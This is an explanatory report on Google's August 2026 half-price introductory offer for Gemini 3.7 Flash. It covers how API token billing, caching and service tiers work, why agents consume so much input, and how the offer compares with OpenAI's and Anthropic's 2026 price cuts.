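# The Gemini 3.7 Flash price cut of August 2026

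## How businesses pay for AI models by the token

Gemini 3.7 Flash is an AI model from Google that takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text. Google released it on 13 August 2026 at $0.75 per million tokens of input and $3.75 per million tokens of output, half the original price of its predecessor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The introductory price runs to 31 December 2026, and Google has scheduled it to double the next day. The change matters most to businesses whose software calls the model thousands or millions of times, and who are billed under rules that don't apply to people using a chat app.

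A person who chats with Gemini in Google's app pays a monthly subscription or nothing. A company that wants to build Gemini into its own product, such as a help desk that drafts replies to customers, uses an application programming interface, or API. The company's software sends a request to Google's servers, which send back the model's answer. Google often offers the same model both ways. Google DeepMind's data sheet *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists both the Gemini app and the API. The later and more expensive Gemini 4 Neon was available to subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans, and to developers at $3 per million input tokens, according to Levytam's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (2026).

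A flat monthly fee works for an app because a person can only type and read so much in a month, but software has no such limit. At its 2026 conference, Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to businesses, reported that 330 of its customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens over the previous twelve months, and that 35 had reached ten trillion. No single monthly fee could suit both these customers and a two-person start-up trying out an idea. A trillion tokens would cost $750,000 at 3.7 Flash's introductory input price and $3.75 million at its output price.

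Google offers developers a free API tier with limited access to some models. In exchange, it uses the content of free requests to improve its products, which it doesn't do with paid requests.

### Tokens, input and output

Before a model can process a text, software has to split it into tokens. A token may be a single character or a whole word, and a long word breaks into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. A million tokens is therefore about 600,000 to 800,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Pictures and sound become tokens too. For live conversations, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives rates of 258 tokens per image and 25 per second of audio.

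Google charges separately for input and output. Input is everything the developer's software sends, including the question, standing instructions, attached documents and the conversation so far. Output is everything the model produces. Developers usually write the two prices as a pair with input first. The introductory price of 3.7 Flash is $0.75/$3.75, so an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

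The price gap between input and output tokens comes from how these models run. All of the input is there when the request arrives, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once, in a single pass through the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set by training). The model has to write its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Writing 2,000 tokens therefore takes 2,000 passes, and the hardware has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each pass. Providers reduce the hardware time per token by running many customers' requests through the same pass, but writing a token still takes far more time than reading one.

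Google charges six times as much per output token as per input token on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a little over eight times as much on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which suggests that the ratio is partly a commercial decision and not just a result of engineering.

Much of the output never reaches a customer's screen. Current Gemini models reason in text before they answer, and Google bills these thinking tokens at the output price. Developers can ask for a summary of the reasoning, but Google still charges for the full reasoning. They can also set the level of thinking, which on 3.7 Flash can be low, medium (the default) or high. Gemini 3.6 Flash also accepted a "minimal" level for buyers who wanted almost no thinking, but 3.7 Flash returns an error for that setting.

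How much thinking tokens add to a bill varies with the task. EvoLink, which sells access to AI models, ran a small test on Gemini 3.6 Flash and counted about six thinking tokens for every answer token at the default level. At that ratio, a customer who sees a 300-token answer may be paying for 2,100 tokens, though 3.7 Flash may behave differently. On EvoLink's harder round of questions, the model scored 2 out of 15 at the minimal level, 10 at low, 10 at medium and 8 at high. The test was too small to show a real difference between 8 and 10. EvoLink also pointed out that the published benchmarks for 3.6 Flash all ran at the high level, so they don't reflect the performance or the bill a business gets at the default level.

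### Cached input

Requests from one application usually begin with the same text. The help desk sends its instructions and the company's returns policy every time, and only the customer's message at the end is new. To avoid reprocessing the repeated text, the provider caches the intermediate results from an earlier call and reuses them. Google passes on most of the saving and charges $0.075 per million tokens for cached input on 3.7 Flash, a tenth of the ordinary input price.

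Caching is automatic, but cache hits are not guaranteed. Google sets a minimum of 4,096 tokens for 3.7 Flash, and advises developers to put large, common material at the start of the request and to send similar requests within a short time of each other. The order matters because the intermediate results for each token depend on all the text before it. If an application puts the current time in the first line of its instructions, the text after it may no longer match the cache.

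Developers who want more control can create a cache manually and pay for its storage, which for 3.7 Flash costs $0.50 per million tokens per hour during the introductory period. Each reuse of a million cached tokens saves $0.675 compared with the ordinary input price, so one reuse an hour covers the storage cost.

### The bill for one call

The cost of a call is then a sum of three products, with each price divided by a million to give the price of one token:

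cost = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (thinking and answer tokens × output price)

Suppose the help desk sends 20,000 tokens and the model produces 2,000, thinking included. At the introductory price, with nothing in the cache:

- input: 20,000 × $0.75 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.015
- output: 2,000 × $3.75 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0075
- total: $0.0225

That is 2.25 cents per call, or $22.50 for a thousand such calls. The output has a tenth as many tokens as the input but accounts for a third of the bill.

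If the instructions and the returns policy make up 16,000 of the 20,000 input tokens and Google finds them in the cache, the 4,000 new tokens cost $0.003, the cached ones $0.0012, and the output still $0.0075. The total falls to $0.0117, about half of what it was. Output is now nearly two thirds of the bill, so a developer looking for further savings would do better to try a lower thinking level than to trim the instructions.

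A few charges fall outside the formula. When the model uses Google Search, Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches after the first 5,000 in a month, or 1.4 cents each. That is more than half the cost of the uncached call above, and one request can set off several searches. Google Cloud doesn't charge for a 3.7 Flash request that fails with an error code, as in an outage. It still charges the full price for a reply that arrives intact but gets the returns policy wrong.

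### Paying less to wait

All prices so far are Google's standard rates. Google also sells the same models at half price to buyers who can wait, and charges a premium to those who need a quick response. The last column below shows what the uncached help-desk call costs on 3.7 Flash.

| Tier | Price against standard | Wait | What the buyer gives up or gains | Example call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full price | Seconds to minutes | The default service | $0.0225 |
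| Batch | Half | Up to 24 hours | Submits many requests together and collects the results later | $0.01125 |
| Flex | Half | 1 to 15 minutes (a target) | Google may drop the request when other traffic rises | $0.01125 |
| Priority | 80% more on 3.7 Flash | Seconds | Goes ahead of other traffic | $0.0405 |

Batch and flex cost the same, so the choice between them depends on the job. Batch suits a firm that wants to sort a million old support tickets by tomorrow. It is impractical when each request depends on the answer to the previous one, because twenty such requests could take twenty days if each used its full 24 hours. On flex, at 15 minutes each, they would take five hours. But flex runs on spare capacity, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will finish any given request, so the buyer's software must be able to retry.

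Google added the flex and priority tiers in April 2026. In *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, Loher and Harrirou (2026) linked the change to the move from simple chat to agents, which mix urgent customer-facing work with background work that can wait. According to Google's *Priority inference*, traffic above a customer's priority allowance drops to the standard tier and is billed at the standard rate.

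### Why agents send so much input

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a tool such as a database search or a program that runs code, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. To handle a refund request, the help desk's agent might look up the order, read the delivery record, check the returns policy, issue the refund through the payment system and then write to the customer. Each step can take one or more API calls.

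Google tells developers that the Gemini API is stateless in its basic mode, meaning that the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. For the agent to continue where it left off, the software has to resend the whole record: the instructions, the customer's message, and every tool call and result so far. The software therefore sends the order details from the first step again in every later step, and the business pays for the model to process them each time.

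A chat also resends its history, but that history stays small because a person types a few dozen words at a time and usually stops after a handful of turns. An agent can run for dozens of steps with nobody typing, and its tools may return whole web pages, long files or pages of error messages. Its requests also include a description of each tool the model may use, which adds input tokens. Gemini also returns encrypted records of its reasoning, which Google calls thought signatures. When an agent uses tools, its software must send these records back with the next request, where they are billed as input tokens.

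Developers can also use a stateful mode, in which the software refers to an earlier exchange by an identifier instead of resending it. The model still has to process the history. Google caches input automatically in both modes. This matters a lot for agents because the repeated material comes at the start of each request, where a cache can match it. The share of an agent's input that qualifies for the cached rate can affect the cost of a run as much as the headline price does.

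### Where Flash sits in Google's range

Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* calls the model the "primary agentic workhorse" of the Gemini 3 family and places it between the Pro models, sold for deep reasoning, and Flash-Lite, sold for high volume. The prices follow the same order. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for jobs such as translation and simple data processing, costs $0.30/$2.50. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2/$12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and more for longer ones. Google keeps older versions of Flash on sale alongside newer ones, so by late October 2026 a buyer could choose among 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

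By then Google also had a new flagship above all of these, Gemini 4 Argon. Google Cloud's *Google models* presents it as the company's frontier model, for demanding work in fields such as coding, finance, law and science. Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have both cost $4/$20 since 1 December, according to Google Cloud's price list. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November at $3/$15, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, pitched it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis.

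Not every Gemini 4 model is a flagship, however. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) describes Hydrogen, which Google released on 12 November, as a workhorse beneath Carbon and Argon. Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), calls it "our daily driver for agentic workflows", which is very close to the job Google had given 3.7 Flash three months earlier. Hydrogen costs $1.50/$7.50, the same as 3.7 Flash will cost from 1 January 2027.

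## Flash prices and rival price cuts before August 2026

From January, Google plans to charge $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, the same prices it first set for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026. At the start of 2026, the newest Flash model cost $0.50 for input and $3.00 for output. Google tripled both prices in May, to $1.50 and $9.00, then cut the output price to $7.50 in July. The last column below shows what the uncached help-desk call, with 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, would have cost on each model at launch.

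| Launch date | Model | Input/output price | Change from the previous Flash | Example call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | $0.50/$3 | | $0.016 |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50/$9 | Both prices tripled | $0.048 |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50/$7.50 | Output down 17%, input unchanged | $0.045 |

The first and last of these prices come from Google's launch posts, *Gemini 3 Flash* and *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. The middle one comes from Google's mid-August price list, which also lists Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10/$0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30/$2.50. Flash had therefore been getting more expensive well before 2026.

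### The May increase

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at its I/O conference. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) that the model cost three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash Preview and six times as much as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its price was close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's $2/$12. When Willison asked the new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, his 11-token request produced 14,403 tokens of output and cost just under 13 cents. The same number of tokens would have cost a little over 4 cents on Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

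A business that sent the same requests and got equally long replies would have paid three times as much. The increase could be larger for agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs each model through a fixed set of tests called the Intelligence Index and publishes the cost. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a cost of $1,552 for the new model at its high thinking level, 5.5 times that of Gemini 3 Flash.

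It is possible to separate the effect of price from the effect of token use, because Google tripled the input, output and cached-input prices alike. Whatever mix of tokens the tests used, the same tokens would have cost three times as much. Willison lists the two bills to the cent:

- Gemini 3 Flash, actual bill: $278.26
- the same tokens at 3.5 Flash prices: $278.26 × 3 = $834.78
- Gemini 3.5 Flash, actual bill: $1,551.60
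- effect of token use: $1,551.60 ÷ $834.78 = 1.86

The price tripled and token use rose by a factor of 1.86, so the bill rose by a factor of about 5.6. The share of the extra $1,273 due to price depends on how the additional tokens are valued. It is 44% at the new rates, at which they were bought, and 81% at the old ones.

Nearly all of the additional tokens were input. Artificial Analysis counted 73 million output tokens for 3.5 Flash and 72 million for 3 Flash, which works out to about $657 and $216. That leaves roughly $895 for input on 3.5 Flash and $62 on 3 Flash. Adjusted for the tripled price, the input bill for 3.5 Flash was still almost five times as large.

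The cause was the number of turns, or passes through the agent's loop. On GDPval-AA, a test of office-type work in which the model can browse the web and run commands, 3.5 Flash took an average of 49 turns per task, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI*. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 23. Since an agent's software resends the whole record at each turn, input grows much faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds the same number of tokens, *k*, to the record, the total input over *n* turns is

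*k* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

This comes to 1,225*k* for 49 turns and 276*k* for 23, or 4.4 times as much input for about twice as many turns. Caching reduces this gap, but even if every repeated token qualified for the cached rate, the longer run's input would still cost about 3.4 times as much at the same prices. That helps explain why the full benchmark run cost about 75% more with 3.5 Flash than with 3.1 Pro, even though 3.5 Flash was a quarter cheaper per token.

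Developers noticed the higher bills. A post on Google's forum, *Gemini 3.5 Flash is actively penalizing developers who write good, efficient prompts*, blamed them on "forced" thinking tokens. The benchmark doesn't support that directly, since thinking tokens count as output and output barely changed. But thinking can also raise the input bill, because the new model could keep its earlier reasoning in context across turns, a feature that *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* calls thought preservation. The post also overstated the price gap with 3.1 Pro by giving 3.1 Pro's batch rate, $1/$6, as its price.

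Google had a case for charging more for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, nine points above its predecessor, and produced text about 70% faster. Its GDPval-AA rating rose from 1,204 to 1,656, well ahead of 3.1 Pro's 1,314. It was weaker at coding, where it trailed 3.1 Pro by ten points on Artificial Analysis' coding index, according to The Decoder.

Google preferred to compare Gemini 3.5 Flash with rival flagships. Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash, eyes token cost, performance balance* quotes Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, promising frontier capabilities at less than half the price, and in some cases a third. The benchmark costs roughly support his claim if the rivals run at their most expensive settings, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $3,357 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5,117. At its medium setting,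 however, GPT-5.5 cost $1,199, less than 3.5 Flash at its high setting. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* also advertised "the same price point as a Flash model", although the price did not match that of earlier Flash models.

The increase affected only businesses that wanted the better model, because Gemini 3 Flash Preview was still on sale at $0.50/$3 in mid-August. Prices were rising at OpenAI and Anthropic too. According to Willison, GPT-5.5 launched at twice the price of GPT-5.4, and Opus 4.7 was effectively 1.46 times as expensive as Opus 4.6 because it split the same text into more tokens. He suspected that all three companies were starting to test how much their API customers would pay.

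### Complaints about token bills

Many large customers were already unhappy with their AI bills by then. In early 2026, some technology companies treated heavy AI use as a sign of productivity, a fashion known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta had an internal dashboard that ranked staff by tokens used. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some had agents do hours of pointless research to climb the ranking. At Gemini 3 Flash's input price, before any caching discount, 60 trillion tokens would cost $30 million.

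Uber became the standard example of what could go wrong. It had encouraged its engineers with a similar leaderboard, and it used up its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. *By every measure, U.S. companies are winning on AI adoption* (Bove, 2026) reported that most of the money went on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said he couldn't link the usage figures to more useful features for customers. Without that link, he said on a podcast in May, the spending "becomes harder to justify" (Fortune, 2026). Uber then capped each employee at $1,500 of tokens a month.

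Other companies were cutting back as well:

- Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of cost, according to Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026).
- Meta and AT&T limited staff use, and Amazon scrapped its usage leaderboard, as Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reported.
- The businesses that used AI most heavily were spending about $7,500 per employee per month, in figures from the expense-management company Ramp that Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, relayed.

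The most widely repeated story has the weakest sourcing. An unnamed AI consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after forgetting to set usage limits. The later articles that mention the sum trace back to this account.

Most of these complaints were about coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the bills grew mainly because employees used so many tokens, so they are weak evidence about Flash. The share of US businesses paying for an AI subscription rose from 46.8% at the start of the year to 50.6%, according to Ramp figures cited by Bove, but finance departments began to ask what each token bought. Vincent Gusdorf, head of AI analytics at Moody's Ratings, told O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, that customers had realised the tools were expensive "as bills started to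 pile in". Rogelberg (2026) reported in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that by August, Uber's chief technology officer was saying the company had lowered its cost per token. Companies trying to do the same have good reason to consider fast models.

### Gemini 3.6 Flash and the small cut in July

Google responded to some of this with its next Flash model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. In its launch post of 21 July, Google said that developers of agents needed "higher token efficiency" and that the model built on customer feedback about 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.6 Flash took fewer reasoning steps and made fewer tool calls. It also used 17% fewer output tokens on the Intelligence Index, and up to 65% fewer on some software engineering tests.

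Using 17% fewer output tokens at a 17% lower price cuts output costs by about 31%. The total bill falls by less because the input price didn't change. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) measured an average cost per task of $0.50, down from $0.59. It describes this as a drop of about 18%, though the rounded figures give 15%. Both are close to an estimate from the May run. Output made up about 42% of that run's bill, so a 31% saving on output would have cut the total by 13%, before counting any saving from fewer tool calls.

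Gemini 3.6 Flash was faster than 3.5 Flash, with the average time per task down from 2.7 minutes to 1.3, but both scored 50 on the index. (The 55 that 3.5 Flash scored in May was presumably on an earlier version of the index.) The cut reversed little of the May price increase. The price of the example call fell from 4.8 cents to 4.5, compared with 1.6 cents on Gemini 3 Flash.

Google released a cheaper model on the same day, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at $0.30/$2.50. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) presented the launch as part of a race to offer the best model at the lowest price. But the new model was more expensive than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cost $0.25/$1.50. The cost per task rose from $0.04 to $0.09, even though the new model used a third fewer output tokens.

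For a business still on Gemini 3 Flash, though, the new Flash-Lite was cheaper, at 60% of the older model's input price and 83% of its output price. Google reported that it also beat the older model on several coding and agent tests, including 74.0% against 65.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. So Google's price for a given level of ability was falling even as the price of the model sold as Flash rose. This helps a business that tests its workload on each new model and moves down a tier when it can, while a business that simply upgrades to the next Flash pays more.

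Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* attributed Google's new emphasis on efficiency and price to open-source models and complaints from enterprises. OpenAI faced the same pressures and responded nine days later.

### OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices

In mid-June, Landymore warned that tokens might never get cheaper, because AI companies were already subsidising them to win customers. Within two months, two of the biggest providers lowered prices or cancelled a planned increase.

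Anthropic moved first, on 30 June, with Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-range model. The regular price was to be $3/$15, the same as for Sonnet 4.6, with an introductory price of $2/$10 until 31 August. The introductory price was a third lower per token, but Sonnet 5 also had a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Willison noted Anthropic's statement that the same text would produce about 30% more tokens than before. Text that counted as a million input tokens on Sonnet 4.6 would count as about 1.3 million on Sonnet 5 and cost about $2.60 instead of $3, a discount of about 13%. At the regular price, the same text would cost about 30% more than on Sonnet 4.6.

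OpenAI's cut was much larger. In late June it had previewed three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, which was fast and cheap. Luna's original price was $1/$6, according to the price timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20/$1.20, and Terra's by 20%, to $2/$12. It left Sol's price unchanged. As Axios noted in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), price cuts often come months after a launch, but these came after three weeks.

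OpenAI said it cut prices because the models had become cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits better routing of requests between machines, faster software and agents that repeat less of their own work. Sol did some of the engineering, rewriting low-level code for the chips and running hundreds of experiments under human direction. OpenAI says the rewritten code helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that the experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Savings of that size could account for Terra's price cut but are far too small to account for Luna's, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for Luna. Axios also mentioned pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

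On 10 August Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent. In a note added to the model's launch page, it said that the $3/$15 price due on 1 September "no longer applies", but gave no reason. Customers would therefore keep paying the same price instead of 50% more from September. Google announced an introductory price of its own three days later.

### Where this left Google

The prices below applied on 12 August, the day before Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash. The example assumes the same number of tokens for every model, which makes Sonnet 5 look cheaper than it is, because its tokenizer would split the same text into more tokens.

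| Model | Input/output price | Example call | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$1.20 | $0.0064 | Down 80% on 30 July |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30/$2.50 | $0.011 | Launched 21 July, above its predecessor's price |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | $0.50/$3 | $0.016 | Same as at launch |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.045 | Launched 21 July |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2/$10 | $0.060 | Planned increase cancelled on 10 August |
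| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2/$12 | $0.064 | Down 20% on 30 July |

Gemini 3.6 Flash was still cheaper per token than Sonnet 5 and Terra, but more expensive than Luna. When Google set the price of 3.6 Flash, the example call cost 3.2 cents on Luna and 4.5 cents on Flash, a gap that a buyer might accept for a faster model or one that takes video. Nine days later, the call cost seven times as much on Flash as on Luna. Artificial Analysis rated the two models about equally capable, with Luna at 51 and 3.6 Flash at 50. Luna needed its maximum reasoning setting to reach that score, which uses more tokens, so the gap in cost per task was probably smaller than the gap in price. But Google's newest Flash model now cost nearly three times as much per call as the one it sold in the spring, and OpenAI had a comparable model for less than half of that spring price.

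## What Google offered on 13 August 2026

On 13 August Google halved the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash for four and a half months. The table shows the model's prices from Google's mid-August price list, in dollars per million tokens.

| Charge | Until 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, input/output | $0.75/$3.75 | $1.50/$7.50 |
| Batch, input/output | $0.375/$1.875 | $0.75/$3.75 |
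| Flex, input/output | $0.375/$1.875 | $0.75/$3.75 |
| Priority, input/output | $1.35/$6.75 | $2.70/$13.50 |
| Cached input, standard | $0.075 | $0.15 |
| Cached input, batch and flex | $0.0375 | $0.075 |
| Cached input, priority | $0.135 | $0.27 |
| Cache storage, per hour | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Every price in the table doubles on the same day. The January prices for batch and flex equal the introductory prices for standard service, so a business whose work can wait could keep its price per token unchanged by switching from standard to either tier. Until the end of December, priority service costs 10% less than standard service will cost in January.

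The offer did not cover Google's charge for web searches, so the percentage saved was smaller for agents that searched a lot. With one paid search, the uncached help-desk call cost 5.9 cents at Gemini 3.6 Flash's original price and 3.65 cents at the introductory price, a saving of 38%.

Gemini 3.7 Flash has the same price per token for prompts of any length. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google doubles the input price for prompts above 200,000 tokens, a length that a long-running agent can reach. The input for a 300,000-token prompt costs $1.20 on 3.1 Pro and 22.5 cents on 3.7 Flash at the introductory price.

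Google Cloud customers pay 10% more, in every tier, if they use a non-global endpoint. An endpoint is the address software sends requests to, and companies can use a non-global one if they want Google to process their data within a region such as the European Union. With the surcharge, the standard price is $0.825/$4.125 and rises to $1.65/$8.25 in January. Google Cloud introduced the surcharge for its newer Gemini models on 1 July.

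Google Cloud gives the discount as credits worth half of a customer's net spending on the model, according to a footnote to its price list. A finance department that looks only at gross charges could therefore miss the discount. The offer also covers CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing security flaws in code, when it runs on an eligible Flash model.

### The matching cut to Gemini 3.6 Flash

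Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* advertised the new model at "half the original 3.6 Flash cost". The new model was cheaper only than the original price of 3.6 Flash, because Google cut 3.6 Flash to the same $0.75/$3.75, with the same end date. The Chinese technology site IT Home mentioned the matching discount in *谷歌推出Gemini 3.7 Flash模型，首发优惠价为原3.6 Flash的一半* (2026), published while it was still 13 August in California.

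Gemini 3.7 Flash cost half what 3.6 Flash had cost the day before. From then on, the two models cost the same per token. A business already using 3.6 Flash got the discount without changing its software, and could move to 3.7 Flash at the same price.

The $0.75 price already includes the introductory discount. The regular price is $1.50/$7.50, which Google has not changed since it launched 3.6 Flash in July. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* puts the new model in "the exact same price tier" as the old one, and Artificial Analysis likewise described 3.7 Flash as keeping 3.6 Flash's standard price, with a discount until the end of the year. Buyers had paid that standard price for only 23 days when the offer began.

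The offer also looks less generous beside spring prices. At $0.75/$3.75, the new model cost 1.5 times as much for input and 1.25 times as much for output as Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which was still available. The example call cost 2.25 cents on 3.7 Flash, about 41% more than the 1.6 cents it cost on the preview model.

Google left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the offer, and its price stayed at $1.50/$9. A customer who had adopted it in May and was still using it now paid 4.8 cents for the example call, more than twice the price on either newer model, and so had a strong reason to switch. On 8 October Google began routing requests for 3.5 Flash on the Gemini API to 3.6 Flash.

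Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and it replaced 3.7 Flash on the API the same day. Requests for 3.7 Flash now go to 3.8 Flash automatically. 3.7 Flash had been on the API for eight weeks and was replaced well before its introductory period ended. The discount carried over to 3.8 Flash, which has the same rates and end date in Google's October price list.

Google Cloud has a different timetable. Its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists 19 November as that model's retirement date on the platform. *Agent Platform Pricing* still listed 3.7 Flash as available, alongside 3.8 Flash, after the release of Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

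### What buyers got for the price

Gemini 3.7 Flash refines 3.6 Flash, which had come out three weeks earlier. Google DeepMind's data sheet refers readers to the older model's documentation for the architecture, training data and hardware. It describes the change as "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". Both models accept about a million tokens of input and return up to about 65,000 tokens of output.

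Google reported large gains on coding and agent benchmarks. The scores below come from its announcement and the data sheet, which also covers several rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Whether code is good enough for production | 43.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 65.3% | 49.0% | 69.6% |
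| AutomationBench | Automating business workflows | 30.4% | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| GDP.pdf | Understanding complex professional documents | 34.0% | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 | Coding through a command line | 85.8% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| OSWorld-2.0 | Operating a computer | 47.9% | 33.8% | 50.2% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office-type work (a rating, not a percentage) | 1,525 | 1,422 | 1,578 |

The AutomationBench result is probably the most relevant one for a business that runs agents. The success rate rose by nearly four fifths to 30.4%, but the model still failed about seven workflows in ten. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test in simulated business software, where 3.7 Flash came first with 62.7%, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 53% and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, with 51.2%. The two versions differ too much to compare their scores, but the outside result supports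 Google's claim that the model is strong in this area.

Google's documents give different figures for some gains. The announcement gives 3.6 Flash 49.0% on DeepSWE, and the data sheet gives it 48.6%. The gap is wider on Terminal-bench 2.1, where the data sheet shows an improvement of 7.8 points and the developer's guide shows 12.1, mostly because the guide gives 3.6 Flash a lower score (73.0%). Artificial Analysis measured a gain of 8 points, which is close to the data sheet's figure. On CharXiv, a test of reading complex charts, the data sheet shows 3.7 Flash scoring slightly lower than 3.6 Flash, with 84.5% against 85.2% without tools and 88.7% against 89.4% with them.

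Terra did better than the table might suggest. The data sheet gives scores for both models on 19 benchmarks, and 3.7 Flash leads on ten and Terra on nine. Terra's nine include DeepSWE, office work, computer use and both versions of Terminal-bench. On the harder version, 3.0, Terra scored 20.8% and 3.7 Flash scored 14.9%. Terra also leads on the Intelligence Index, 57 to 56.

Price is the better argument for Flash here. The example call cost 6.4 cents on Terra, 2.8 times as much as on 3.7 Flash. But Google compares its introductory price with prices that have no end date, and gives the offer's expiry date only in a footnote. At Flash's January price, the call costs 1.4 times as much on Terra. On Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which is priced at $1.25/$4.25 and scored 57 on the index, the same call costs 3.35 cents. That is more than 3.7 Flash's 2.25 cents before the new year, but less than its 4.5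 cents after.

Google also left GPT-5.6 Luna out of the comparison. Even after the offer, the example call cost 3.5 times as much on 3.7 Flash as on Luna, but 3.7 Flash scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index than Luna had in July.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was also fast. Artificial Analysis measured about 340 output tokens per second, nearly three times Terra's speed, and an average of 1.7 minutes per task at the high thinking level. That is 40% faster than Terra at its maximum setting, but slower than the 1.3 minutes measured for 3.6 Flash in July. Google said in its announcement that the new model "thinks more diligently" and puts more effort into planning and tool calls. Google bills for thinking tokens, so halving the price per token did not necessarily halve a customer's bill.

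### Why Google cut the price

Google's stated purpose was to help customers "scale production-ready agents cost effectively", meaning to move agents from trials into everyday use affordably. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) repeated the theme under the line "Build better agents at a lower cost". In the announcement, Google credits developer feedback and algorithmic advances for the new model but doesn't connect either to the price. OpenAI attributed its July cuts to cheaper serving, but Google doesn't explain what allowed it to lower the price or why the offer has an end date.

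The Chinese business outlet Yicai compared the offer to a half-price trial voucher in *DeepSeek涨价，谷歌降价* ("DeepSeek raises prices, Google cuts them", 2026). It inferred that Google wanted to make it cheaper for developers to try Flash and migrate to it, and then to establish Flash as the default model for agents. One developer it quoted called the input price almost crazily cheap for an agent model. Another thought the harder test was whether the model could get through hundreds of steps without straying from the task unnoticed.

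Yicai's inference is plausible. A business that moves an agent to a new model has to rewrite prompts and test the results, and a few months of low prices help pay for that work. Switching away later would also cost money, so some customers would stay in January even at twice the price. The discount on 3.6 Flash also fits this explanation. It probably cost Google little, because few customers would have kept paying double for a weaker model that they could replace by changing a line or two of code. All of this is inferred from the terms of the offer, and Google has not confirmed it.

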